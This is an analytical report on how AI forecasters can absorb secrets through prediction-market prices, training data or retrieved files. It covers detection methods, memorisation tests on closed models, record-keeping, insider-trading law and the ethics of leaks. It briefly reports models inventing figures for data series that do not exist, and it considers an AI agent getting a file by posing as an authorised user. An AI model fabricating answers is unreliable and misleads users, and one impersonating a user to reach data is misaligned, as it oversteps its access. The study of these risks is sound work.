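The score is also biased on contracts with deadlines, because their prices should fall while nothing happens. Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening within 30 days, and its chance of happening on any given day stays the same until it happens. After 20 quiet days, a fair price is about 11 cents. If the event then happens, the score is (0.11 − 0.30) ÷ 0.70, or about −0.27, even though nobody made a mistake. If insiders had pushed the price back up to 30 cents, the score would have been zero, as if nothing had leaked.

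*Information Leakage at Population Scale* corrects for this by comparing the price with its expected decline. With the correction, the typical score for contracts on formal regulatory decisions since late 2024 rose from −0.21 to −0.02. For contracts on scheduled announcements, it stayed near −0.8, so those prices had moved away from the outcome by more than the passing of time could explain. For now, the score is better suited to studying a few well-documented contracts than to warning an AI forecaster that a price reflects secret information.

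### Taking out suspicious trades

If a developer could identify the insiders' trades, it could estimate what the price would have been without them and give the forecaster that price instead. In the example of the officer who pushed the Iran contract from 10 cents to 40, the corrected price would be about 10 cents.

The first difficulty is that other traders react. Suppose the officer's own purchases moved the price only to 25 cents, and people copying the officer moved it the rest of the way. Subtracting the officer's trades leaves 25 cents, which still reflects the secret. If we also subtract the copiers' trades, we might remove trades by people who had their own good reasons to buy.

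Identifying insiders in time is also hard. Mitts and Ofir's method uses each trader's profit, which nobody knows until the market settles. *ForesightFlow* proposes signals that are available earlier, such as whether an account is less than 48 hours old, has traded in fewer than three markets or gets its money from a single source. Nechepurenko had not yet trained the detector and estimated that only about 10 to 30 well-documented cases were available to train it on.

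Even a fairly good detector would mostly flag innocent people. Suppose 100 of 10,000 traders are insiders, and the detector catches 70% of them but wrongly flags 20% of everyone else. It would flag 70 insiders and 1,980 other traders, so only about 3% of those flagged would be insiders. Removing every flagged trader's trades would discard a lot of honest information, including what the hobbyist learns by watching tanker aircraft.

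Nechepurenko suggests screening accounts first, then scoring each market, and finishing with a human review. This should reduce false alarms, but a legal investigation would still have to determine whether a trader had secret information. A developer might reasonably use the flags as a warning instead of a correction, by showing users both the current price and the price before the suspicious trades began.

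### Testing what a closed model remembers

None of these checks covers a secret that the model learned in training. Companies don't usually let outsiders inspect their models or training data, but outsiders can ask a model about particular information to test whether it remembers it.

Kotawala (2026), in *NumLeak*, asked several models without search how far the US stock market's return exceeded the interest rate on safe government debt in particular months. Claude Opus 4.7's answers had a correlation of 0.99 with the true figures, and 60% were within a quarter of a percentage point. On five less familiar series from the same data library, no model got that close more than 15% of the time. This suggests Opus remembered the market figures, because a general feel for financial numbers should have helped with the other series too.

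Kotawala also asked about series that don't exist. Three Claude models declined all 180 times, while five models from other companies invented a number 295 times out of 300. So a precise answer is weak evidence that a model remembers something, unless the tester also asks about things that don't exist.

A model's failure to give the right answer when asked is also weak evidence that it hasn't memorized it. Kotawala trained a small open model on 480 invented monthly figures and varied how often each one appeared. After five appearances, the model's answers were on average almost unrelated to the true figures. But it gave the true figure the highest probability among several candidates 67% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. In one run, the model ranked the true figure first for 29 of 30 months but stated it for only five. Outsiders usually can't see these probabilities in closed models,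 so asking questions can miss a memory that still influences forecasts.

Such a memory can also affect answers to other questions. Kotawala gave Claude Sonnet a date and asked it to rate the mood of the stock market. The ratings correlated at 0.74 with the market's actual returns, which might look like good judgment. After Kotawala statistically removed the part of the ratings that could be predicted from the returns the model remembered, the correlation fell to 0.02. This is like rerunning a forecast without a source, except that the source is in the model's memory.

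A one-line instruction not to give such figures blocked nearly every attempt to get them, even when the user insisted. So a model may still have learned a fact that it refuses to state. Kotawala warns that such instructions don't fix the problem for people testing the model.

Testing a model for secret information requires knowing what to ask, so an outsider who doesn't know the secret can't run the test. A company could test whether a model knows its unpublished sales figures, preferably with invented figures for comparison. It would have to keep the real figures out of its questions, because including them could leak them.

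### Keeping records while the forecaster works

The most practical step for the operator of an AI forecaster is to save what it reads. For each forecast, the software could store every price and the text of every page it retrieved, along with the exact time of retrieval, which run used them and what probability each run gave. These records should come from the software rather than the model's explanation, which often leaves out sources that mattered. Depositing a dated copy with a third party would stop the operator from quietly changing the records later.

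With these records, a developer can also rerun a forecast without one source, even if the original web page has since changed. If a secret comes to light months later, the operator can find out which forecasts it affected. Prosecutors charged Van Dyke, for example, more than three months after the alleged bets on Maduro's removal. An operator with good records could list every forecast that used the price of one of those contracts while the trades were going on, rerun each one without that price, and tell the users whose answers changed.

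By the time anyone becomes suspicious, records of the relevant trades may be unavailable. For the contract on US forces entering Iran, the public index that Nechepurenko used had individual trades only from April 8 to 11, after the mission. It showed that 332 accounts had traded in both that contract and one on a ceasefire, but not who had bought before the mission.

Saving more data with each price would also help. If the record includes the price a day earlier and the largest recent trades, a user could see, for example, that the chance of a strike rose from 10% to 40% in an hour, on purchases by one new account, with no public news. That is a reason to ask questions before relying on the forecast.

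But records of this kind cover only the last step in how information reached the forecast. They can show that a forecast used Polymarket's price, but not what the buyers knew. They also omit what the model learned in training, unless its developer recorded that too.

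## When is it illegal to forecast or trade on secrets through an AI system?

Forecasting alone doesn't violate insider trading laws, but trading on a secret or passing it to someone else to trade on can. In the US, trading on a secret is generally illegal only if someone broke a duty of confidence or used deception to get it. A person who trades on an AI forecast based on a public market price therefore runs little legal risk, even if insiders moved the price. The risk is much greater when the system has access to confidential files. Courts have not yet ruled on insider trading through an AI model, so most of these answers come from applying older rules.

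### When a secret is off limits

No US federal statute explicitly bans insider trading, as Axelrod and Engelmyer explain in *Prosecuting Insider Trading in the AI Era*. Courts derived the ban from a general law against fraud in trading securities, such as company shares. Fraud requires deception, so trading isn't illegal just because the trader knows more than others.

The "classical theory" covers a company's own insiders. An executive who learns that sales have collapsed can't sell shares before the news comes out, because executives owe a duty to shareholders. The information has to be material (important to investors) and nonpublic (not widely released).

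The "misappropriation theory" covers outsiders. In *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), a partner at a law firm traded on a client's secret plan to take over another company. He wasn't working on the deal and owed no duty to the target's shareholders. But the Supreme Court held that a person commits fraud by trading on confidential information in breach of a duty to its source, here the firm's client.

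Someone who receives a tip can also be liable. Under *Dirks v. SEC* (1983), the recipient is liable only if the insider broke a duty by giving the tip for a personal benefit, and the recipient knew or had reason to know of the breach. The benefit can be as small as the pleasure of making a gift to a relative. In criminal cases, the federal appeals court that covers New York also requires proof that the recipient knew about the benefit. Raymond Dirks was not liable because the former executive who tipped him was trying to expose a fraud rather than profit from it. According to Manabat, the Supreme Court also affirmed in *Dirks* that traders owe no general duty to one another.

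Analysts may also combine many small facts into a valuable conclusion, which lawyers call the mosaic theory. It is legal for an AI forecaster to work out from 300 public pages that a merger is coming, even if its conclusion matches a secret memo. The mosaic can include nonpublic facts if none of them is material and no agreement restricts their use, according to Michael and colleagues. But one material secret among the sources can defeat a mosaic defence. Several well-known defendants, including the hedge fund manager Raj Rajaratnam, have used this defence and lost.

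### Forecasting without trading

Insider trading requires someone to buy or sell, so an investor who decides to keep shares because of a secret generally hasn't committed it. A company that publishes a forecast that a military strike has a 40% chance of happening, but never bets on it, hasn't committed insider trading either, even if the forecast relied on leaked information.

Passing on a secret can still be illegal after it has been turned into a probability. Suppose a banker gives an AI forecaster the papers for an unannounced merger, gets an answer of 95% and sends only that number to a friend, who buys the shares. A court would probably treat the number as a tip because it conveys the secret.

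Other laws can apply even when nobody trades. A person who uploads a client's files may break a confidentiality agreement, and someone who reveals a classified plan may commit a crime. Publishers who played no part in a leak have more protection. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court sided with a radio host who had broadcast an illegally recorded phone call on a matter of public concern. That reasoning might protect a public forecast based on a leaked document, but the case involved a human broadcaster, not an AI system.

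### What it means to trade "on the basis of" a secret

Prosecutors have to show that the defendant traded "on the basis of" the secret. US courts disagree about what that phrase means, and the Supreme Court hasn't settled it.

| Court or regulator | What the government must show |
|---|---|
| Second Circuit (*Teicher*, 1993) | The trader knowingly had the secret when trading |
| Eleventh Circuit (*Adler*, 1998) | The trader used the secret, though having it creates a strong inference of use |
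| Ninth Circuit (*Smith*, 1998) | The trader used the secret, with no such inference in criminal cases |
| SEC (Rule 10b5-1, 2000) | The trader was aware of the secret when trading |
| Eighth Circuit (*Anderson*, 2008) | The trader actually used the secret |

The SEC meant its rule to end the dispute, but some appeals courts still require proof of use. Axelrod and Engelmyer think more courts may follow, because the Supreme Court has told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of the law.

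AI can also give insiders an excuse for their trades. Someone with a secret tip could ask an AI system about the company, get a long analysis that favours buying, and claim to have traded because of the analysis. This wouldn't help in a court that only requires proof that the trader knowingly had the inside information. Where prosecutors must prove that the trader used it, the analysis might create reasonable doubt, although asking the AI an hour after receiving the tip would look suspicious.

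The same dispute could matter to a firm whose AI system had one secret document among hundreds of public ones when it made a forecast. If the firm reran the forecast without the document and got the same answer, it would have some evidence that the secret made no difference. That evidence could help the firm under the "use" standard, but it would be largely irrelevant under the "knowing possession" standard if someone at the firm knew the system had the document.

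### Looser rules for event contracts

Mitts and Ofir write that most prediction market contracts on wars or economic figures probably aren't securities, so the SEC's rules don't cover them. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) is the main federal regulator for these contracts. Its Rule 180.1 bans intentional or reckless fraud in futures, commodities and swaps. Swaps are a broad class of financial contracts that includes those whose payments depend on an event with economic consequences.

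Rule 180.1 is modelled on the SEC's fraud rule but leaves more room for trading on private knowledge. Commodity markets exist partly to let businesses protect themselves using what they know about their own operations. An oil company that knows its wells are running dry can trade oil futures without disclosing that fact. As Levin, Deegan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct*, the rule creates no general duty to disclose secrets. Trading on confidential information is generally unlawful only if the trader got or used it deceptively, in breach of a duty to its source.

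This rule is close to the misappropriation theory but has no equivalent of the classical theory. An employee who secretly bets on the date of an employer's product launch may well break the rule. If the company placed the bet, it would be using its own information, so the case against it would be harder to make. Levin and colleagues also point out that a trader who can influence the event may be guilty of manipulation.

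The Commodity Exchange Act gives extra protection to nonpublic government information. Since 2010, it has banned federal employees from using such information from their jobs to trade futures or swaps for personal gain. It also bans anyone from stealing such information and trading on it.

### Europe's focus on the information

The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation bans trading on inside information, including by anyone outside the company who knows, or ought to know, that it is inside information. Liability therefore depends less on who owed a duty to whom. The EU's highest court ruled in 2009 that if someone had inside information when they traded, courts may presume they used it unless they show otherwise.

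The difference matters most for people who learn a secret by accident. In 1984, a US court cleared the football coach Barry Switzer, who had bought shares after overhearing an executive discuss company plans at a track meet. The executive hadn't meant to tip him and gained nothing from it. Switzer would probably lose under today's EU rules, because he knew who was talking and could tell that the information was valuable and secret.

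The regulation also bans people from recommending a trade on the basis of inside information, and from following such a recommendation if they know or ought to know that it relies on such information. It separately bans disclosing inside information except in the normal course of a job. Someone who shared an AI forecast that revealed a company's secret results could therefore face legal trouble even if nobody had received a benefit.

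But the regulation covers markets in financial instruments, such as shares, bonds and contracts tied to them. Many bets on wars or elections may instead fall under national gambling laws. For those bets, US law could be the stricter of the two, even though it requires a breach of duty.

### Reading a price that insiders moved

Suppose a user buys the Iran contract because an AI forecaster raised its forecast after the officer's purchases. The officer may have committed a crime, but the user almost certainly hasn't. Anyone could see the price, the user owed no duty to the government, and the officer didn't give anyone a tip.

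The answer would probably be the same if the user bought oil futures or shares in a weapons maker, and the EU's rules should also allow the trade because the price was public. No court has considered such a case involving an AI system, but traders have always reacted to prices that might reflect someone else's secret, and there is no obvious reason why using software to read the price would change the result.

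The user would lose this protection by working with the officer, or by getting information from the exchange that other people couldn't see. For instance, an exchange employee might connect a forecaster to customers' unfilled orders, which are confidential even though the price will soon reflect them.

### Copying suspected insiders

Someone who uses a tracking tool to copy a suspected insider's bets may believe a crime has taken place and hope to profit from it. This feels closer to insider trading than reading a market price does, but it is probably still legal under US law.

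Tipping rules apply when an insider passes on information in breach of a duty. An officer who buys contracts hasn't tried to tell the copier anything and gets no benefit from being copied, except perhaps a higher price for the contracts. The copier sees only that an account made a large purchase, which Polymarket publishes, and has to guess why. The ban on stealing government information also seems hard to apply, because the copier hasn't taken anything from the government.

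A prosecutor might respond that the copier deliberately avoided learning the truth. That argument would be stronger if the copier and the account's owner knew each other. If an officer told friends to watch a certain account, each purchase would be a signal that a court could treat as a tip. A tracking service that paid insiders to identify their accounts would also be at legal risk.

The law is less certain in Europe, where a copier can be liable without a link to the insider. The copier's best defence would be that they relied on public trades, since conclusions drawn from public data generally don't count as inside information. Neither the US nor Europe has a known case about copying suspected insiders through an AI system. An exchange could also forbid such trading in its own rules, which Levin and colleagues say are sometimes stricter than the law.

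### Training on or searching confidential files

The legal risk is clearest when someone knowingly connects an AI system to confidential files and then trades on its answers. If a partner at a law firm used an AI forecaster to search a client's merger papers and then bought the target's shares, the case would look much like *O'Hagan*, because the AI system would only be a way of reading the papers.

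Responsibility is harder to assign when an employee trades without knowing that the system's answer came from another team's merger papers. The employee probably lacks the intent needed for fraud. Michael and colleagues write that courts would look at the people who chose the model's data, set its permissions and supervised its use, and wouldn't have to decide what the model "knows". The firm may be responsible for what those employees knew or deliberately avoided finding out.

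The law is less clear about secrets in training data. The law firm Gesmer Updegrove argues that a company may be liable for trading with a model trained on inside information even if no human read it. It also describes a more ambitious theory, which it calls untested, that the training itself would count as misuse. Prosecutors would still have to show that the information was secret and important at the time of the trade, and that someone had the necessary intent. It is also unclear whether a company "possesses" a secret that has left only a faint trace in a model.

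A model could also use one company's secrets to forecast or trade another company's shares. In 2024, the SEC won a case against Matthew Panuwat, who bought options in a similar company after learning that Pfizer was buying his employer. A model trained on confidential merger documents might make the same connection. Michael and colleagues suggest that the current SEC may be less interested in such cases.

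Files found on the open web can be risky too. A leaked document is public once major newspapers have reported it, but an obscure file may still count as secret. An American who finds such a file by chance and owes no duty to its source is probably free to trade on it, but a European who recognises that it is secret may not be. The legal risk is greater if an AI agent gets the file by pretending to be an authorised user. A US appeals court held in 2009 that a hacker who lies about their identity to get a company's results can commit securities fraud even if they owe no one a duty.

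### The Virtu case

Many lawyers expect the first AI cases to concern how firms protect secrets, not how they trade. US law requires brokers and investment advisers to have written policies reasonably designed to prevent the misuse of inside information, and a firm can break this rule even if nobody trades on a secret.

The usual example is the SEC's case against Virtu Americas, which carried out orders for large investors and also traded for itself. The SEC (2023) alleged that for about 15 months, the firm's own traders could use a shared login to see customers' completed trades. A Virtu trader could have noticed that a pension fund was buying a stock all day, guessed that it would continue the next day, and bought first. The SEC called this a significant risk and did not have to prove that anyone had done it.

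The SEC filed the case on September 12, 2023, and a federal court entered the final judgment on December 2, 2025, according to the SEC's *Virtu Financial, Inc.; Virtu Americas LLC* (2025). Virtu Americas neither admitted nor denied the allegations. Besides paying the $2.5 million, it accepted a permanent order not to break the rule on protecting inside information. The SEC dropped its other claims, including all those against the parent company.

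The dropped claims accused both companies of misleading customers about the barriers between the two businesses. National Law Review's *SEC Settles with Broker-Dealer for Policy and Procedure Violations* (2025) points out that the court had already refused to dismiss those claims. At the hearing on dismissal, lawyers for both sides agreed that no earlier case gave guidance on the rule about policies.

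Lawyers see a model for AI cases here because trading systems often learn from data like customers' orders. A regulator could ask who had approved the data and what would have stopped the system from misusing it. It wouldn't need to trace a particular forecast to a particular secret, which is very hard to do with a trained model. Gesmer Updegrove expects early cases to focus on poor records of training data and on firms that overstate their controls.

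Virtu is only a partial guide because it ended in a settlement. Whether a policy is reasonable depends partly on what similar firms do, but firms haven't yet agreed on standards for AI, according to Michael and colleagues. They suggest keeping each deal's files separate, limiting which models and employees can access them, and recording what the system produces. The rule covers only brokers and investment advisers, so an independent forecasting website would probably not have to follow it.

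### Prosecutions over prediction market bets

The most important current case is the prosecution of Gannon Van Dyke, the soldier accused of betting on the capture of Nicolás Maduro. Fisher (2026) reports in *Opening statements in trial of soldier who allegedly bet* that his trial in Manhattan was due to open on December 8, 2026, after jury selection the day before. The charges include using confidential government information for personal gain, stealing government information, commodities fraud and wire fraud. Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty, and his lawyer says the bets broke no law. The CFTC has also sued him in the same court, alleging insider trading and market manipulation.

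Prosecutors say the alleged crime is not new, because Van Dyke signed agreements to keep the information secret and then used it to make money. Their argument applies the misappropriation theory to a soldier. The kind of contract is new, though, and the commodities charges depend largely on whether Polymarket's contracts are swaps. Federal appeals courts disagree about how far that term covers prediction markets.

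Prosecutors argue that bets on Maduro's capture are "inherently economic" and would be swaps even under the Sixth Circuit's test (Tupikova, 2026, *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps*). The CFTC also got permission to argue against dismissing the charges (Law360, *CFTC Weighs In On Criminal Case Over Soldier's Maduro Bet*). Whether the contracts are swaps was still undecided shortly before the trial (Tupikova, 2026, *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets*). If they are not, some of the charges could fail even if Van Dyke did what prosecutors allege.

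Wire fraud, which covers schemes to take property using electronic communications, doesn't depend on that definition. But the federal appeals court in New York held in *United States v. Chastain* (2025) that the misused information must have had commercial value to its owner. Mitts and Ofir doubt that military plans always meet this test, since a government doesn't plan a raid to sell the information.

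A case about company secrets may avoid that problem. Prosecutors have accused a former Google software engineer of making more than $1.2 million on Polymarket by using the company's confidential information. Law360's *Defense Gears Up To Fight Polymarket Insider Trading Case* reports that the engineer's lawyers were considering several defences in July 2026.

By March 2026, Israeli authorities had also indicted a civilian and an army reservist for allegedly using classified wartime information to bet on Polymarket. Mitts and Ofir see the case, brought under Israeli law, as close to the misappropriation theory.

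No AI forecaster or user of one is accused in these prosecutions. A conviction would make it clearer that the original trader broke the law, but wouldn't by itself make it illegal to read the price that resulted from the trade.

### What regulators, exchanges and Congress have done

The CFTC's enforcement staff issued an advisory on February 25, 2026, after two cases involving contracts on Kalshi. In one, videos on social media appeared to show a political candidate betting on his own candidacy, and Kalshi contacted him the same day, according to Mondo Visione's *CFTC Enforcement Division Issues Prediction Markets Advisory* (2026). The other involved a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast. Both traders received modest fines. In the advisory, the staff confirmed the CFTC's view that it can use Rule 180.1 against misconduct in prediction markets.

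On November 23, the CFTC announced a final rule on how exchanges report data about event contracts. From January 29, 2027, the rule will require exchanges to collect data on traders' identities (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*). This should make it easier to find the person behind a suspicious bet, but only on exchanges that follow the CFTC's rules.

On December 4, the CFTC approved another rule, on contracts that involve war, terrorism, assassination, gaming or illegal acts. CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026) reports that the rule sets out how the agency will judge whether such contracts are against the public interest, though Fisher describes it as a ban. The rule takes effect 60 days after publication. If the CFTC uses it to block contracts on military action, AI forecasters would lose some of the prices most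 likely to reflect military secrets.

Exchanges can punish traders without proving a crime. Kalshi's rules ban insider trading, and the company checks users' identities. Hong (2026) reports in *Kalshi cracks down on insider trading* that the company flagged trades by former congressman George Santos on contracts about the State of the Union address. Kalshi sent its evidence to the CFTC and began its own action against Santos. It says it will try to repay affected traders if it recovers any money. Federal officials have also investigated whether a former White House teleprompter operator used advance knowledge of President Trump's speeches to bet on which words they would contain.

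Representative Ritchie Torres has introduced a bill, H.R. 7004, to stop federal elected officials, political appointees and congressional staff from trading on prediction markets when they have relevant inside information. Mitts and Ofir doubt that it would have prevented the best-known cases, because other laws already cover American soldiers and the bill would not cover the Israeli reservist or the suspected company insiders. As they describe it, the bill also applies only to officials who trade, so it would not stop people from using an AI forecaster that drew on prices moved by those officials' trades.

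## Is it wrong to use an accurate forecast that came from a leak?

Using a forecast that came from a leak usually isn't wrong if the user had no part in the leak, had no good reason to suspect it, and doesn't add to the harm. That doesn't excuse the leaker, or a company that builds a forecaster to search for secrets. Most of the disagreement is about whether a more accurate public forecast can justify the breach that produced it.

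### The case for letting insiders trade

The American law professor Henry Manne gave the classic defence of insider trading in his 1966 book *Insider Trading and the Stock Market*. An insider who knows good news buys shares, which moves the price towards where it will be once the news is public. Manne also thought this did little harm to the people on the other side of the trade. Suppose a share costs $50 and will be worth $60 after an announcement. If an insider's purchases raise the price to $55, someone who has to sell that day gets $5 more per share than they otherwise would.

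This argument holds for people who would have traded at any price, but not for someone who sells only because the price has reached $55 and would otherwise have kept a share worth $60. Prediction markets probably have more traders of the second kind, since few people sell a contract on a military strike because they need the cash. If the officer's purchases push the Iran contract from 10 cents to 40, a trader who would have stayed out at 10 may decide that 40 is too high, bet on "No", and lose 60 cents per contract when the strike happens.

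The economist Robin Hanson, who has promoted prediction markets for nearly 40 years, favors letting insiders trade in them because it makes the forecasts more accurate. "You want them trading," he told Fortune (2026). *Prediction Markets Need Informed Traders*, a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026), argues that the resulting forecast benefits everyone, not just the trader who wins the bet.

That benefit can be large. In June 2025, many Middle East experts dismissed the prospect of an American strike on Iran's nuclear programme. According to an article in Asterisk (2026), prediction markets put the chance of a strike that week at 58%, and it later emerged that seven stealth bombers were already on their way. The article names shipping companies and energy traders as the clearest beneficiaries of forecasts about the later war with Iran. They can get a warning from a public price without knowing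 any officials.

Hanson's earlier work is more cautious than the interview suggests. *Insider Trading and Prediction Markets* (2007) is mainly about companies that want their own staff to bet on questions such as whether a merger would succeed. If every employee can see the answer, they all become insiders who may not trade the company's shares. Hanson prefers to let each company set its own rules on insider trading, because the company bears most of the costs. He accepts that well-informed traders may expose a company's secrets, or even sabotage the company to profit from a fall in its share price.

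The same principle, applied to a government, would forbid the officer's bet, because the government owns the secret and hasn't allowed anyone to trade on it. Hanson told Fortune that society has to balance organisations' wish for secrecy against the public's wish to know, without going to either extreme. He didn't dispute a senator's description of a soldier's bet on a coming mission as an "operational risk".

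Hanson also discusses a rule that would make well-informed traders announce each trade, perhaps an hour before they could trade with ordinary people. If the officer had to do this, other traders could raise their prices first and would lose much less money. But the announcement would warn Iran, so a rule that protects traders can make things worse for the owner of the secret.

### Who a leak harms

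Other traders lose whatever the insider wins, apart from fees. Tom Rietz, a finance professor on the board of the Iowa Electronic Markets, agrees that insiders make forecasts better. But in an article from the Tippie College of Business (2026), he warns that they can take money from people who are hedging. For example, a shipping company might buy "Yes" contracts on a strike as insurance. If insiders buy first, the insurance costs more.

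The organisation that owned the secret suffers a different harm. Someone it trusted betrayed it, so it may tell fewer people next time. A ministry that shares a plan with ten people instead of fifty has fewer people who might spot a mistake. It may also publish less, leaving honest forecasters with less to work from. A leak can therefore improve one forecast and make later ones worse. This harm is hard to measure because nobody can count the documents that an organisation would otherwise have shared.

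Leaks about military action can get people killed. *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets* (Landymore, 2026) reports a warning that it would be naive to think foreign intelligence agencies aren't watching these markets. A price that jumps from 17% to 51% in an evening might be enough for an enemy to move aircraft or put air defences on alert. The security expert Bruce Schneier considers insider betting on politics and military action far worse than insider betting on sport, which already distorts games (*Insider Betting on Polymarket*, 2026).

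A competent enemy may already know from other sources, such as the movements of tanker aircraft, that a strike is likely. But planners also try to hide the exact hour, and many of the suspicious bets on military action came in the last hours before an attack. The public also benefits least from a forecast that late, since a shipping company can do much less with 71 minutes' warning than with a week's.

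### Protecting the secret instead of the other trader

In *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities* (2026), the law professors Jonathan Macey and Luca Enriques argue that prediction markets shouldn't copy the stock market's approach to insider trading. They identify four harms of insider trading in stock markets. It takes information that a company paid to produce, and it can reveal the company's plans to competitors. It gives managers a reason to delay news or take bad risks. It also makes professional dealers charge everyone more to trade, which raises businesses' cost of capital.

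Macey and Enriques think most of these harms are much smaller in prediction markets, which don't finance companies or hold anyone's pension. American shares are worth about $60 trillion, while all outstanding contracts on Polymarket and Kalshi's US platform are worth less than $500 million. The only important thing a prediction market produces is its price, which informed trading usually makes more accurate. In the hours before the announcement of the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize, the winner's price rose from below 2% to above 70%. They think the market was working as it should, and the problem was how the Norwegian institution guarded its secret.

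Macey and Enriques don't defend the insider's breach. They would protect "the confidence, not the counterparty". Under this rule, a Google engineer who bets on the company's secret data wrongs Google, and a soldier who bets on a secret raid breaches public trust and endangers national security. In both cases, they would rely on existing laws and employers' rules rather than ban people from trading just because those people know more than others.

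This makes good sense for company secrets, but the comparison of market sizes is barely relevant to military ones. A $34,000 bet can endanger a raid as much in a small market as in a large one, perhaps more, because it moves the price further. Punishing the soldier afterwards also doesn't undo the warning.

Their evidence also weakens the argument that forecasts need insiders. They accept Gomez-Cram and colleagues' finding that skilled traders using public information supply most of the accuracy, and cite the same team's estimate that likely insiders account for about 0.2% of trading volume. If so, the public would lose very little accuracy on most questions if people who break a duty were kept out.

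Macey and Enriques are stricter about contracts whose outcome a trader can control. They compare these with life insurance on a stranger, which gives the policyholder a reason to want the stranger dead. British law has banned such insurance since 1774. George Santos, for example, posted misleading messages about whether he would attend the State of the Union address so that the price of Kalshi's contract on his attendance would move in his favour. The CFTC ordered him to give up about $17,600, pay a penalty of $17,500 and stop trading for three years. An insider like this can profit by making the price less accurate, which would also mislead an AI forecaster that followed the price.

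They would keep most such contracts off exchanges, along with those that create severe incentives to reveal secrets. It isn't clear how this would apply to the contracts that have caused the most trouble. They see no problem with a contract on regime change in Iran, but Van Dyke allegedly bet on a similar one about Venezuela.

### The leaked statement on AI extinction

A small case shows that a leaked forecast can have little value. On May 30, 2023, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The signatories included Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who run three of the leading AI companies.

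Ten days earlier, someone who knew a statement was coming had opened a play-money market on Manifold on whether another well-known statement on AI risk would appear by the end of May. Traders quickly moved the price from 50% to 10%, and then insiders began to buy. By May 23, one user had seen the text, the signatories and the release date and told two others. All three bet heavily on "Yes".

CAIS needed more time to collect signatures and prepare for the press, so it asked the market's creator to delete the market. The creator sold their shares and asked Manifold whether it could remove the market. Manifold replied that it had no policy of deleting markets to protect secrets, and suggested ways to draw less attention, such as hiding revealing comments. The creator hid some comments and changed their user name, which made people more suspicious. CAIS never contacted Manifold directly, and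 Manifold learned whose secret it was only after publication.

The insiders then flooded the comments with jokes, and some users concluded that the price was high only because people were having fun. A few insiders also agreed not to buy above 55%, so they could keep buying cheaply without giving themselves away. One of Manifold's best forecasters was 95% sure somebody had inside information, but he was unsure of the date. He put the chance of publication by the end of May at 55% and lost play money by betting on "No".

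The price was still only 59% when the statement appeared. An AI forecaster that copied it would have had a Brier score of 0.17 on this question, compared with 0.81 for the earlier price of 10%. But it is hard to think of anyone who would have made a better decision because of this improvement, since a few days' notice of a public statement, unlike a warning of war, protects nobody.

CAIS's director, Dan Hendrycks, argued that an early leak could have left CAIS without a press release when reporters called. He accepted that people learned more from the market about whether a statement was coming, but thought a botched release would leave the public worse informed overall. Manifold argued that such a market might build anticipation, or prompt someone to write a statement if the forecast showed that none was likely. A member of its team later conceded that neither benefit amounted to much here.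 The harm CAIS feared didn't happen either, and the statement made headlines around the world.

People also argued about whether the market had "predicted" the statement. Some said that anyone who correctly says in advance what will happen has made a prediction, while others said that someone who has already read the announcement is leaking it. The forecast's score is the same under either definition. CAIS seems to have had the better case on whether the forecast was worth the breach, since the leak created a real risk for almost no public benefit.

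One signatory, the AI researcher Katja Grace, profited in a more considerate way. She had heard when the statement would appear, stayed up refreshing the page, and bet only once it was public. Her bets moved the price from 59% to 92%. She still had an advantage over other traders, but her bets revealed nothing before the statement was published.

### What an AI forecaster changes

An AI forecaster can spread a secret to people who never look at a prediction market. Asterisk points out that chatbots already give implicit forecasts when people ask about the risks of a holiday or a business plan. If a chatbot uses a market price that reflects an officer's secret, its answers may reveal some of that secret to someone planning a trip to the Gulf and to thousands of others, including people who want to stop the strike.

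The forecaster can also remove the signs of where the secret came from. Rohanifar, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *Prediction Laundering*, describe how Polymarket itself does something similar. They build on the philosopher John MacFarlane's idea of knowledge laundering, in which a claim passes from someone who is unsure of it to someone who treats it as settled, and the doubts get lost on the way. They divide the process into four stages:

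- Polymarket's staff choose which questions people can bet on, and reject those that are vague or distasteful.
- The price merges bets made for different reasons. One participant would bet against his own candidate to soften the blow of a defeat, but other people would read the bet as a prediction.
- The main page doesn't show who moved the price. It can look as if many people agree when one person has a very large account.
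- Once Polymarket settles a contract, the page shows only "Yes" or "No" and omits any argument over the result.

Their evidence comes from four months observing Polymarket and related online forums, and from sessions with 27 people. Each participant explored real market pages while thinking aloud, answered questions, and reacted to examples such as screenshots of very large bets. One said that a number attached to an outcome felt less like an opinion and more like the truth, although she knew it came from guesses and incentives.

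The study shows well how people can misread a price, but it can't show how many do, because the researchers recruited participants through their own networks and referrals and don't claim that the group is representative. They also focused mainly on motives and money, not secrets, and didn't test any AI systems. In an essay, *Prediction markets allow the powerful to buy truth*, they add that chatbots now collect market prices and present them to millions of people as objective truth. That is plausible, but their interviews don't establish it.

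In most of their examples, laundering makes weak evidence look strong. But an insider like the officer has very strong evidence, and the market makes it look like an ordinary estimate by a crowd. An AI forecaster hides the source further when it turns the market price into its own probability and explains it with news reports. A user who would have objected to relying on a military secret then can't tell that the forecast relies on one.

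Rohanifar and colleagues suggest that exchanges should warn users when a few large accounts are driving a price. An AI forecaster could pass that warning on, although a large account may simply belong to a rich person with a strong opinion.

AI forecasters might also make leaking more profitable, but this is less certain. If their users bet on the forecasts, they could push up the price of the Iran contract soon after the officer buys. An officer who has finished buying can then sell at 40 cents and keep the profit even if the strike is later canceled. But an officer who wants to buy more has to pay the higher price, which can reduce the profit. People who read a forecast without betting don't change the officer's profit. The incentive to leak would be much clearer if forecasting companies started paying for tips.

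### What researchers do with stolen data

Researchers already face a similar choice when hackers publish stolen data. In 2009, a hacker took about 32 million passwords from RockYou, a company that made apps for social networks, and the list spread online. Security researchers have since used it to study how people choose passwords. They could hardly have got the same information honestly, because few people would hand over their real passwords. The results help to protect accounts.

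The *Menlo Report*, a 2012 guide to ethics in computer research published by the US Department of Homeland Security, recommends that researchers weigh the benefits of their work against the possible harms, including to people who never agreed to take part. Republishing a list of names and passwords could hurt the people on it again, even if the list is already public. The case for using stolen data is strongest when no legitimate source would do, the work adds no further harm, the researchers disclose where the data came from, and nobody pays the thief.

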